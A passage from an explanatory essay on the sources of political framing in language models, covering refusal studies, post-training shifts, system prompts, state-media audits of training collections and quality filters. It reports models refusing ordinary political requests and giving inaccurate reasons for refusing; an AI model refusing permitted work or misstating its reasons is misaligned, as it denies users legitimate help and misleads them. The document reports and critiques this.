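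But the Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable account of why it refused, and some are plainly wrong. For example, some models cite a rule against criticising any leader but will criticise Trump. The aim of protecting users also explains little about Taiwan, and refusing would be a clumsy way to protect them. A model could instead write the flyer and add a warning about the law, or ask where the user is.

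The second explanation is that developers did not test for these effects. The Oversight Board writes in a follow-up article, *An Export We Don't Want*, that "inadequate due diligence rather than deliberate censorship" could explain many of them. On this account, a company teaches its model to be careful with illegal or dangerous requests but does not test how it handles Thailand's insult laws, so the model extends that caution to them. The Board has not traced such a process. The Associated Press reports in *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* that several AI companies did not immediately reply to its questions about the study.

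Differences between models from the same company suggest that the refusals come from inattention rather than deliberate policy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 percent of the requests about restrictive countries, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none. A company could choose different rules for two products, but it is hard to see why Google would want to protect Thai dissidents from one model and not the other. The results for Gemini 3 Flash and Grok also show that developers can train a capable model without these refusals, so those who leave them in are responsible for the outcome, even if they never intended it.

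The two explanations are compatible, because developers may have taught a sensible concern for safety and then failed to check how broadly the model applied it. A fairly simple experiment could separate them by repeating the requests with a line saying that the user lives in Brisbane, where the protest is taking place. If the refusals disappeared, concern for local users would be the better explanation.

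### The same model before and after post-training

The evidence so far comes from finished models, which reflect everything their developers did. Comparing a pretrained model with its post-trained version better isolates the effect of post-training, because both were trained on the same pretraining text. Bladon and Bent made this comparison on seven pairs of small open models, and the strength of their evidence depends partly on the details of their method.

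In a typical scenario, one country's military aircraft enters another's airspace and the second country shoots it down. One government says that the pilot made a navigation error, and the other says that the incursion was deliberate. The researchers inserted the names of real countries, swapped their roles, and asked models two questions: which country had acted more justifiably, and which had acted less justifiably. A model that truly favours one side should name a different country in each answer. In many scenarios, models did not do this consistently, so the main analysis keeps only 31 of the 79. A looser standard that keeps 75 gives results in the same direction.

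Bladon and Bent report preferences as log-odds, where 0 means no preference between China and its opponent and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15 before post-training to +2.91 afterwards, or odds of roughly 18 to 1. All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China, but only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. The other three Chinese models finished near or slightly below neutral.

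Seven pairs are too few to show much about developers in general. If each model had been equally likely to move either way, at least six of the seven would move in the same direction about one time in eight. The probability is about 3 percent in a test that also uses the size of the shifts. Qwen is the strongest single case under either calculation, and its change is too large to dismiss as noise.

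For the Western companies, a shift "towards the developer's country" means a shift away from China, which is not the same as a shift towards home. Mistral, the only French model, disfavoured France in English after post-training, with a score of −1.46. The Western models were also hardest on China when its opponent was a country in the Global South rather than a Western ally. This looks more like a bias against China specifically than a bias towards a Western bloc. The Mistral score is shaky, however, because it reflects only a small share of the model's possible responses. In English, the two permitted answers received only 9 percent of the finished model's probability and 0.04 percent of the pretrained version's.

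The comparison does isolate the stage at which the verdicts changed, but it leaves three things open.

Post-training may have created the leanings or brought out ones the models already had. A pretrained model has had little training in giving verdicts, so it may answer close to fifty-fifty even if its training text has taught it strong associations. The Western results fit the second possibility rather well, because all three pretrained Western models were already slightly unfavourable to China and post-training pushed them further the same way. Qwen is harder to explain like this, since its pretrained version was also slightly unfavourable to China but post-training moved it in the opposite direction.

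It is also unclear which part of post-training produced the framing. Developers may have written rules about China, hired raters who shared certain views, or used example answers from another model. The effect may also have been unintended. Post-training uses text too, and a developer who draws examples from news articles reintroduces the mix of sources at this stage. Showing that post-training caused the framing therefore does not show that the developer chose it.

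Finally, the result comes from asking models that are small by current standards, with seven to nine billion parameters, to judge invented incidents. It does not show where the flagship models behind commercial chatbots get their leanings, and outsiders cannot repeat the test on most of those models because the companies do not release the pretrained versions.

### Chinese and American models on the same English questions

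If developers' loyalties were the main cause, Chinese and American models' answers should differ most on questions about China and the United States. The Board's study allows this comparison with all the models answering in English, and the result depends on the measure used.

Refusal rates alone do not distinguish the two DeepSeek models from their American competitors. The DeepSeek models refused 30 and 35 percent of the requests about restrictive countries, while Gemini 3 Pro and Llama each refused 30 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59 percent.

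DeepSeek-V3 gave favourable answers about China's authorities in all 60 of its clear responses, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84 percent of its 56. Grok did so in 2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3 percent. Only 2 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers about Turkey were favourable, so the pattern does not extend to restrictive governments generally. This is strong evidence that something specific to DeepSeek affects its answers about China. The cause could be Chinese law, a decision by the company, or a larger share of Chinese state-coordinated media in its training text.

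The American models do not favour their own government in the same way. Only 3 percent of Grok's 31 clear answers about American authorities were favourable, about the same as its rate for China. Its answers were unfavourable about most governments, though about half of those on Taiwan were favourable. The Board suggests some models may answer "no" by default when asked whether to support a politician. A low score for China is therefore not enough to establish a pro-Western lean, and must be compared with the score for Washington on the same questions.

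Other tests show less difference by developer nationality. *PowerBench* predicted that the lean would follow the developer's country, but Chinese and American models leaned the same way on every type of request. In the CSIS benchmark, Qwen2 and DeepSeek V3, like the American and French models, gave more escalatory advice to Western powers. A pattern shared by Chinese and Western models suggests a common cause. Overlapping web text is an obvious candidate, but companies also use similar post-training methods, and some may train on one another's outputs. *PowerBench* may also have missed a real difference between Chinese and American models.

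The results for Alibaba's Qwen show that a developer's nationality is an unreliable guide to its model's political leanings. In Bladon and Bent's scenarios, the finished Qwen 2.5 was by far the most pro-China model. On Salnikov and colleagues' historical accounts, a larger Qwen 2.5 chose the American version somewhat more often than the Chinese one. When Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models in Chinese, Qwen 2.5 was more favourable than Baidu's model to figures who support the United States and Europe. They suggest that Alibaba was aiming at an international market and Baidu at a domestic one. The three findings could all be right, since they come from different tasks and two sizes of model.

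Models from a single country, or even a single company, can differ just as much. Buyl and colleagues found Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok at opposite ends of the range among American models. Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with equality and the environment, and Grok to those associated with national sovereignty. CSIS found that Meta's smaller Llama model chose escalatory responses while its larger one tended to reduce conflict. Company policy is unlikely to explain the difference between the two Llama models.

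Comparisons by nationality have a more basic weakness as a test of whether developers' choices explain a model's framing. DeepSeek and OpenAI differ in the text they collect, how they filter it, how they post-train and which laws they obey, and any of these could explain why their models disagree. Such comparisons are better at ruling out explanations. For instance, the Russian model GigaChat's preference for American accounts makes it hard to argue that models simply repeat their home government's line.

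### Instructions and published rules

System prompts are the easiest developer choice to test, because researchers can change the instructions without changing the model. When Salnikov and colleagues told models to answer as a "Chinese patriot", GPT-4o-mini chose the Chinese account 95 percent of the time, up from 19 percent, and GigaChat chose it 100 percent of the time, up from 14 percent. The models had evidently learned to recognise and defend a Chinese position during training, and one short instruction was enough to make them do so.

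Asking for an unbiased answer free from stereotypes had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini, which chose the American account in 83 percent of its answers with this instruction and 81 percent without it. The instruction probably had less effect than "Answer as a Chinese patriot" because it does not specify which account to favor. A model that already treats the American account as correct can follow the instruction without changing its answer.

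Company rules often resemble the second kind of instruction. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guidelines for how its models should behave, tells them to take an objective point of view by default. The Board notes that Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. Neither principle settles whether a model should write that Russia "annexed" Crimea or that Crimea "rejoined" Russia. The principles' effect is easier to see in refusals. Both Claude models declined many of the Board's opinion questions and offered facts or several perspectives instead. Grok almost never declined, and xAI says it wants to "maximize" users' control. The Board concludes that developers' choices probably have a strong influence on whether most models give political opinions.

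xAI has gone further than most companies in publishing the system prompts that it gives Grok. A version from July 2025 told the model to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. As a rule about sources this is unusually direct, and on paper it applies equally to the *New York Times* and Russian state television. In practice, it would probably do most to discount whichever outlets Grok reads most, and it gives no guidance on what to trust instead.

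Published rules show what a company wants from its model, but not whether the model complies. The Board's study did not test the prompts used in consumer chatbots. It accessed the models through cloud services and replaced any such prompt with its own: "You are a helpful assistant. Follow the user's instructions exactly." It also switched off the cloud providers' optional safety filters. The differences it found between models must therefore come mostly from the models themselves, and a person using the Grok or Claude app might get different answers. To measure the effect of xAI's rule about the media, someone would have to ask the same version of Grok the same questions with and without that rule, and let it search the same pages both times.

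## Which countries' outlets are in the training text

According to the Western-sources view, Western outlets supply most of the news in language models' training text. The state-media view is that government-controlled outlets supply a growing share, especially in languages with few other publishers. Researchers can test both claims on open training datasets, most of which start from Common Crawl.

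### Language is a poor guide to country

English is by far the most common language on the web. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts it at 49.5 percent of websites in August 2026, against 6.0 percent for Spanish and 5.9 percent for German. Training collections consist of pages rather than websites, but Common Crawl acknowledges that its data, too, "has always been biased towards English content". In FineWeb-2, the multilingual companion to FineWeb, Li and colleagues count 699 million pages in Russian, 636 million in Chinese, 496 million in German, 441 million in Spanish, 400 million in Japanese and 360 million in French.

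These figures do not show who published the pages. Russia's RT, China's Xinhua and Qatar's Al Jazeera all publish in English. Web addresses help only a little, because 55 percent of the addresses in a 2025 release from Common Crawl were on generic domains such as .com, which do not indicate a country. Researchers have to match websites to publishers to learn which countries' outlets a collection contains.

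Early audits examined C4, a collection that Google built from Common Crawl in 2019 to train its T5 models. Dodge and colleagues documented its contents in 2021, and two years later the Washington Post found that the Russian state outlet RT was one of C4's larger news sources. Russian state media were therefore already in a widely used English collection before the current argument about them began.

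### Counting state media in FineWeb

The audit by Li and colleagues is the largest count so far. They used the State Media Monitor, a database that sorts state and public media companies into seven types by their funding, ownership and editorial control. The researchers merged three of these types into "controlled" and the other four into "independent". They had a language model suggest a web address for each newspaper, channel and station, checked the suggestions by hand, and ended up with 1,183 addresses from 173 countries. They then extracted every page from those addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, so the counts cover only pages that had passed FineWeb's quality filters.

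These ten countries supplied the most English pages:

| Country | English state-media pages | Share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.7 million | 58% |
| Russia | 8.26 million | 100% |
| Australia | 6.67 million | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 6.35 million | 0% |
| Canada | 4.98 million | 0% |
| Singapore | 4.61 million | 100% |
| South Africa | 3.75 million | 100% |
| Qatar | 3.58 million | 100% |
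| Ireland | 2.65 million | 0% |
| China | 2.35 million | 100% |

The five Western countries in the table, plus France (1.36 million) and Germany (1.02 million), account for about 38.7 million pages. That is nearly half of the English total and 3.6 times the 10.6 million pages from Russia and China combined. On its own, this comparison supports the Western-sources view.

Under the State Media Monitor's 2025 labels, which Li and colleagues apply to every year, the United States is the largest source of state-controlled English text in the collection, ahead of Russia. The American state-controlled text, about 9.2 million pages, all comes from the US Agency for Global Media, the federal agency behind Voice of America, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia. The Monitor moved the agency from independent to controlled in 2025, so under the 2024 labels these pages would all have counted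 as independent.

"Controlled" describes who sets an outlet's editorial line, not whether the outlet is anti-Western. Singapore, South Africa, Qatar, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Egypt together supply about 19 million English pages, almost all from controlled outlets, which is more than Russia and China supply. These seven governments have very different relations with Washington, so there is no reason to expect their outlets to push a model in the same direction.

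### What lies behind the 93 percent

The audit found that controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39 percent in the first crawl (2013) to 93 percent by mid-2025. These percentages cover only state-media pages, so the rise does not mean that government propaganda now makes up most of the English training text.

State media are a tiny part of English FineWeb. They made up 0.36 percent of its pages in 2013, about 0.6 percent in early 2017 and 0.19 percent in mid-2025. Multiplying these figures by the controlled and independent shares gives the number of pages of each kind per 10,000 English pages:

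| Crawl | Controlled | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14 | 22 |
| Early 2017 | 39 | 20 |
| Mid-2025 | 18 | 1 |

The 93 percent figure mostly reflects the near disappearance of independent public broadcasters. Controlled outlets are only slightly more common than they were in 2013, and about half as common as in 2017.

The year of the ratings affects the size of the trend but not its direction. An outlet that lost its independence in 2024 counts as controlled in the 2013 crawl too. When Li and colleagues used the 2022 ratings instead, the controlled share still rose from 33 to 82 percent.

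The effect on a model also depends on which crawls its developer uses, because the older crawls still contain pages that public broadcasters once let crawlers copy. When the country figures for all the crawls from 2013 to 2025 are added up, roughly 57 percent of English state-media pages come from controlled outlets, compared with 93 percent in the latest crawl. A developer who trained only on recent crawls would get a sample of state media weighted much more toward controlled outlets than one who used the whole collection.

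FineWeb also keeps repeats of the same page from different crawls, so its English counts partly reflect which outlets keep old articles online at a stable address. Li and colleagues examined 3,000 articles with repeated addresses and found that 59 percent were identical, while the rest differed slightly in headers, footers or layout. FineWeb-2 has few such repeats, and removing repeated addresses only reduces its state-media pages from 39 million to 37 million.

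### Who blocks the crawlers

A website's owner can place a file called robots.txt on the site, listing which automated visitors may fetch which pages. The file is a request and cannot physically stop a crawler, but Common Crawl says that its own crawler respects it. (The crawler also limits how hard it works any one server, so highly ranked sites tend to be underrepresented even when they allow crawling.)

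Controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages jumped from about 70 percent in the last crawl of 2023 to 81 percent in the first crawl of 2024, and from 85 to 91 percent between two crawls in early 2025. Publishing habits rarely change that suddenly, and the timing fits a wave of opt-out requests from publishers. Li and colleagues attribute the shift, in which the number of independent pages fell, to these opt-outs. The earlier jump, in 2016, had a different cause, since the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady.

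This is an inference from page counts, and it may reflect the decisions of very few organisations. Australia, Britain, Canada and Ireland supply 20.7 million of the roughly 33 million independent English pages. If the main public broadcasters in those four countries all blocked the crawler, most of the independent category would disappear from new crawls, even if hundreds of smaller outlets changed nothing. That would not show that independent journalism in general has left the training text.

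Private newspapers have more reason than state outlets to block crawlers. If they have done so, as public broadcasters apparently have, the Western share of freely crawled news is shrinking too. Developers can also license articles directly from publishers, and a count of crawled pages would miss that text.

### The missing private press

The audit leaves out the outlets that matter most to the Western-sources view. It includes the BBC but omits Reuters, the *New York Times* and every other private company that the State Media Monitor does not list. Li and colleagues point out that private outlets dominate the mainstream media in countries such as the United States. They add that it would be better to measure the audited outlets' share of news pages than their share of all pages, but they did not calculate it.

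State media's share looks larger when measured against news pages alone than against all pages. If one English page in twenty were news (an invented figure, for illustration), state media's 0.19 percent of all pages would be about 4 percent of the news. Whether English news text leans Western would then depend largely on the nationality of the outlets that publish the other 96 percent. The private Western press may well supply most of it, but the audit provides no evidence for or against this.

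Page counts also don't show what the outlets write about. Li and colleagues sorted statements from controlled Russian and Ukrainian media into topics. Their English sample had 215,984 Russian articles and only 4,066 Ukrainian ones, and more than 1,100 of its 1,476 topics contained only Russian statements. Russian outlets disproportionately covered topics such as Edward Snowden's asylum and the Libyan civil war, while the Ukrainian articles in English were mostly about Ukraine.

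Unlike Kyiv, Moscow in effect runs a world news service in English. English training text will include the Russian state's account of events in Libya alongside Western press coverage, but little from the Ukrainian state on the subject. However, a country's share of the text in one language is a poor guide to its share in another. In Russian and Ukrainian, the two sides were close to even, with 432,329 statements from Russian articles and 428,557 from Ukrainian ones.

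### Where state media are a large share

The balance differs in languages with little text online. The table shows state media's share of all FineWeb-2 pages in six languages, and the proportion of those pages that came from controlled outlets.

| Language | All pages | Share from state media | Of which controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 59% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 63% |
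| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 3% |
| Swahili | 1.2 million | 4.7% | 8% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83% |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4% | 91% |

State media supply more than one in six pages in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. This is the audit's strongest figure for the state-media view, since a model has few other sources for learning how people write about politics in Uyghur. The published figures do not divide each language by country, so they do not show whether the pages come from Beijing. Radio Free Asia also published in Uyghur during the years the crawls cover, and the 2025 labels class its American parent agency as controlled. Some of the "controlled" Uyghur text could therefore be sharply critical of China. The remaining 41 percent of the Uyghur state-media pages come from outlets with no label.

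Turkmenistan has one of the world's most restricted presses, but state outlets account for only 8.3 percent of Turkmen pages. The other pages may still repeat government wording and may include little independent news.

By contrast, foreign broadcasters must have written nearly all the state-media text in Hausa and Swahili. The audit found about 40,000 state-media pages in Hausa, which is spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger, but Nigeria's state outlets supply just 323 pages in all languages other than English. It found about 57,000 in Swahili, but Kenya and Tanzania together supply only about 2,500 pages outside English. More than nine in ten of the Hausa and Swahili pages come from outlets rated independent. The most likely source is European public broadcasting in African languages. If so, models get Western-funded journalism in these languages through state media, which neither the Western-sources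 view nor the state-media view would lead one to look for.

### State wording beyond state websites

Only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2 are classed as state media by web address, and a quarter of those come from independent outlets. But this count misses copies of state articles on forums, company pages and local portals. In the first of their six studies, Waight and colleagues searched for the wording of state articles instead.

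They used the 189 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, another open collection derived from Common Crawl. They compared these with two sets of text that the state is known to have influenced: 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier study had traced to scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

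The researchers compared two documents by splitting each into overlapping runs of five consecutive words and calculating the cosine similarity, a standard measure of overlap. If no run repeats within either document, the similarity is s/√(mn), where the documents have m and n runs and share s of them. Scores range from 0 for texts with no run in common to 1 for identical texts. The threshold for a match was 0.2, which two documents of 500 runs each reach when they share 100. A long page that quotes a few sentences of an official article will usually fall below this threshold.

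The threshold identifies copying fairly well. Two research assistants read pairs of documents that scored between 0.2 and 0.3 and judged whether one had copied from the other or both had copied from a third text. One assistant saw copying in 86 percent of the pairs and the other in 95 percent. Most matches were partial, often because the web page combined several unrelated items.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text. Among documents that contained keywords for political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.3 to 24 percent depending on the keyword, while the rate for documents about football or the weather was close to the overall average. The higher rates matter most for framing, because a model learns how to describe Xi Jinping from pages that mention him.

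Only 12 percent of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. This probably explains much of the gap between 1.64 percent and the 0.2 percent in FineWeb-2, though the two audits also used different collections and different source lists.

Waight and colleagues also report that matched documents are 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This ratio favours their case because they identified the matched documents by wording but the Wikipedia pages by web address. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording too, the ratio was still about 12 to 1. They believe their overall match rate is too low because the two sets they matched against contain only part of what the state scripts. When they checked against 7.2 million articles from Xinhua and the transcripts of a state television news programme, all the match rates were higher.

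A match means that the texts share wording, but the tone of the page may differ. A critical article that reproduces a long official statement would count, as would a foreign newspaper quoting one. The study also has no English counterpart. Officials in Washington and London issue statements too, and news agencies send identical paragraphs to thousands of websites. Applying the same method to White House releases or Reuters copy could show how much of the English text about NATO repeats a few Western sources. That would test the Western-sources view better than any count of state broadcasters' pages.

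### Closed models

All of these figures describe open collections, and outsiders do not know whether the leading commercial models saw FineWeb, CulturaX or something quite different.

Waight and colleagues looked for signs that language models had been trained on state-coordinated text. They picked the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished this text from the rest of CulturaX, gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each, and checked how they completed it. The models came close to the original wording for between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases. They did no better, and some did worse, on phrases typical of the general Chinese web, many of which are boilerplate, such as the notice that reprinting an article does not imply endorsing it.

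The test is good evidence that such wording was in the training text, but it doesn't measure how much. Models memorise text that recurs in their training data, and the researchers deliberately chose phrases that recur often, so a high score could come from a few heavily copied slogans. The models they tested in January 2025 are also several generations old, and the public broadcasters' pages have mostly disappeared from new crawls since those models were trained.

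## How quality filters change the mix

Developers discard most pages in a web crawl before training a language model. The makers of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), simple rules removed 76 percent of them, and a check for English removed another 2.5 percent. Depending on what the filters measure, filtering on this scale could change which countries' outlets dominate the news in a training collection, even if nobody intended it.

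### Early filters: popular links and approved examples

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a collection of web pages called WebText. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues) explains that raw Common Crawl had serious quality problems and that checking it by hand would have cost too much. OpenAI relied on Reddit users' votes instead, collecting every page linked from a Reddit post with at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). After removing duplicates and all of Wikipedia, it had slightly over 8 million documents.

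OpenAI did not release WebText, but other researchers built an open replica, OpenWebText. Gururangan, Card and colleagues counted the documents from each of its sources in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). The BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most, with 1.5 percent each, followed by the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times*, Reuters, HuffPost, CNN, Canada's CBC, the *Daily Mail* and Disney's go.com. All ten are American, British or Canadian, and together they supplied about 11 percent of the collection.

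OpenAI's use of popular Reddit links to select GPT-2's training text is the clearest case of a filter pulling a collection towards Western news. Reddit's users linked to what they read, so this could happen without anyone at OpenAI preferring Western news. But GPT-2 is an old model, and few developers could now train a large model on popular links alone, because there are too few of these links.

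GPT-3, which followed in 2020, already needed far more text. Its developers returned to Common Crawl and trained a classifier to find pages that resembled text they trusted. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes the procedure:

1. Take WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books as examples of good text.
2. Take unfiltered Common Crawl pages as the contrast.
3. Train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to tell the two groups apart by the words on the page. It gives every page a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for pages that look more like the good examples.
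4. For each page, draw a random number from a Pareto distribution with α = 9, and keep the page if the number is greater than 1 minus the score.

The random draw lets a few low-scoring pages through, which the developers wanted for variety. The draw comes from a function in the NumPy library, which, according to its documentation, uses a shifted Pareto distribution that starts at zero. The chance that a draw exceeds x is therefore (1 + x)^−α. A page with score s survives if the draw exceeds 1 − s, so with α = 9 its chance of surviving is (2 − s)^−9.

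| Page's score | Chance of survival, α = 9 | Chance of survival, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 9% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 15% |

Filtering can turn a moderate difference in quality scores into a very large difference in the training text. Suppose two outlets each have a million pages in the crawl, and every page from the first scores 0.9 while every page from the second scores 0.5 (these scores are hypothetical). The filter keeps about 424,000 pages from the first outlet and 26,000 from the second, so the mix shifts from 50/50 to roughly 94/6.

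The result depends heavily on α. *The Pile* (2021), an open collection, used the same rule with α = 3, which kept 24 percent of its Common Crawl pages. At α = 9, its classifier would have kept 6 percent. With α = 3, the two invented outlets would end at 72 to 28. Developers also have a practical reason not to filter too hard. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tested models trained on text filtered at six strengths. Gururangan and colleagues report that aggressive filtering worsened the models' performance on later tasks.

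### Similarity to Wikipedia, and blocklists

*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019), a paper by Facebook researchers, used Wikipedia alone as the standard. The researchers trained a separate small language model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. Each model predicts the next word (or part of a word) from the four before it. They then measured how badly the model predicted each web page, using perplexity, which is the exponential of the average penalty that language models minimise in training. A low perplexity means that the page reads like Wikipedia. They sorted the pages in each language into three equal groups, called head, middle and tail.

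Journalism and other well-written text ended up in the head. Some valid writing, such as chatty blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums, ended up in the tail because its vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's. Wenzek and colleagues therefore did not delete any text based on its score, but they made it easy for others to do so.

Because each language has its own cut-off, a Russian page is ranked only against other Russian pages, with Russian Wikipedia as the standard. A developer who keeps the head in every language therefore leaves the balance between languages roughly unchanged. Within Russian, the filter could still favour an official news agency over a blogger.

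Another kind of quality filter takes its examples of good text from pages that Wikipedia cites. Meta used one for its first LLaMA model, so Wikipedia's rules about acceptable sources could indirectly affect whether the filter kept pages that no Wikipedia article cites.

Blocklists are blunter filters. C4, Google's 2019 collection, excludes any page containing a word on a list of obscene and offensive terms. Such a list cannot distinguish abuse from a report about abuse, and Gururangan and colleagues cite evidence that it disproportionately removes text by and about minority groups. Other blocklists apply to web addresses. Olmo 3's developers used lists from FineWeb and the earlier RefinedWeb collection to remove pages whose addresses contained banned words or parts of words.

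Of the common filters, only a blocklist of web addresses could exclude a news outlet by name. A developer could keep RT out of a model's training data by adding one line to the list.

### What developers use now

Two open projects from 2024 changed what classifiers look for. To build FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, researchers had one of Meta's Llama models rate several hundred thousand pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They trained a smaller classifier to imitate the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3, roughly a tenth of FineWeb. The DataComp-LM project compared filters by training models on the text each one selected. Its preferred classifier, which also kept about a tenth of the pages, learned from examples of instructions with good answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

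Neither standard obviously favors one country, and neither was designed with news in mind. A routine report on a summit teaches a schoolchild little and does not answer a question, so news from every country may score poorly on both. The 93 percent controlled share that Li and colleagues found in the latest English state-media pages comes from ordinary FineWeb and could differ in FineWeb-Edu. A language model now does the first round of grading, which could also introduce a slant. *Geopolitical Parallax* raised the same concern about language models that score news quality.

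Developers of open models still report mixing old and new methods. Olmo 3's early steps mostly follow DataComp-LM's. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of English and French models, describes a classifier trained on 500,000 documents labelled low, medium or high quality on criteria that included grammar and suitability for the audience. The classifier scored 75 out of 100 on F1, a common measure of accuracy, so it must have mislabelled many pages.

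To select French pages for Gaperon in 2025, its developers combined these labels with the 2019 method's head, middle and tail labels, which are based on perplexity. They kept head pages of high or medium quality and middle pages of high quality, and discarded the rest.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks pages by their similarity to the questions in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and keeps the top 10 percent of the text. If the benchmarks lean towards American schoolbooks or law, the training text will probably lean the same way, and a developer could cause this just by trying to get a better test score.

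### Whose writing the GPT-3 filter prefers

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 classifier from its published description, using OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a large books collection as examples of good text. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers suit this test because they are all roughly the same kind of publication, and researchers can learn a lot about the communities that produce them from their postcodes.

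Newspapers from schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores, but each effect was modest. The average score was 1 percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. Together, the school and neighbourhood characteristics explained only 14 percent of the variation in scores between newspapers.

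Topic and style had larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on average than one about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. Professional news articles generally scored higher than the students' work, as expected given the examples the classifier learned from.

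The filter apparently does not favor reliable reporting. If it did, its other preferences would matter little for the accuracy view. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as highly factual and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085). With samples this large, the test would normally detect even a fairly small difference.

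This filter may well have favoured Western outlets, but for reasons closer to length, formality and subject than to accuracy. That differs from the accuracy view, in which filters favour these outlets because they select for accuracy. An invented story in the style of a news agency would pass as easily as a true one. However, the test covered only one filter and used ratings of whole outlets, so some articles from the "unreliable" group were probably accurate.

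The classifier did not match other human judgements of quality either. On 12,100 essays from an English-language examination, its scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' (r = 0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than essays about travelling in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience. The classifier also scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays lower than fan fiction.

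### Which regions lose pages

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied how filters treat writing from different countries, which cannot be learned from American school newspapers. They used the "about" pages on which website owners describe themselves. They collected 10.3 million websites with English text, identified a country for 6.5 million of them, and ran ten filters on a random page from each site. Six filters judged quality, and four judged whether a page was in English.

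One of the six was a set of rules that Google's DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model and that RefinedWeb later reused. The rules remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, or that lack common English words such as "the" and "with". They removed 31 percent of pages from Eastern Asia and 30 percent from Southern Asia, compared with 26 percent from North America and from Northern and Western Europe. The gap is small. If Eastern Asia and North America began with equal numbers of pages, the mix after filtering would be about 48 to 52. Central Asia also lost 26 percent, so not every region outside the West had higher losses.

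The largest regional difference came from CLD2, a language filter that the builders of the Pile used to identify English. It was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, though it removed only about 5 percent of pages overall in this test.

Lucy and colleagues examined paragraphs that the language filters had rejected and found two causes. The filters sometimes misclassified English text as another language when it contained many foreign names of people, places or products. Other pages were multilingual, such as those with the same text in English and Chinese. Part of the gap also reflects the websites' purposes. About 29 percent of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a group that mainly described equipment and product quality, and filters tend to give product lists low scores. But Asian pages still got the lowest scores from every language filter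 when the researchers compared sites on similar topics. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores.

This may apply less to news, because most of the sites belonged to businesses and other organisations. Xinhua's English service publishes whole articles in English, with few product lists, so most of the reasons for removal do not apply to it. A small bilingual newspaper in Taiwan or Malaysia is more likely to be filtered out.

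Some filters keep pages from news sites at a much higher rate than other pages. Lucy and colleagues simulated keeping only the top-scoring 10 percent of all pages. A classifier trained on GPT-3's mixture of examples of good text kept 27 percent of the pages from news and media sites, and one trained on Reddit links kept 32 percent. A classifier trained only on Wikipedia did not rank news sites among its highest-scoring types of site. The choice of examples can therefore roughly triple news sites' share of the pages in the training text, apart from any effect on which countries' news is kept.

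### Style and viewpoint

As documented, none of the filters described here uses an outlet's government, owner or political position. Developers could use URL blocklists to exclude outlets on those grounds, but FineWeb's blocklists evidently do not exclude all Russian state media, since millions of pages from those outlets passed its filters.

The number of pages that survive filtering doesn't show what share of the original pages was kept. Russian outlets may have lost nine tenths of their pages while British outlets lost half, or the reverse, and nobody could tell which without seeing the raw crawl. FineWeb's filtering code is public, so researchers could run it on unfiltered pages from outlets such as Xinhua, RT, Reuters, Al Jazeera and a few small African newspapers, and measure what share of each outlet's pages passes each step. That would be a much more direct test than anything based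 on school newspapers or "about" pages.

State news agencies publish plenty of text with the features that quality filters reward. Xinhua and TASS put out long, formal reports, mostly in the third person, about presidents and elections. Their style is closer to that of Reuters than to that of a dissident's blog. In a country where copy editors work for the official press and independent writers use blogs and forums, a filter based on Wikipedia or newswire could increase the state's share of the text. This would support the state-media view, and the cause would be the filter's disregard for viewpoint. Neither Gururangan and colleagues nor Lucy and colleagues measured this effect, so for now it is only a plausible guess.

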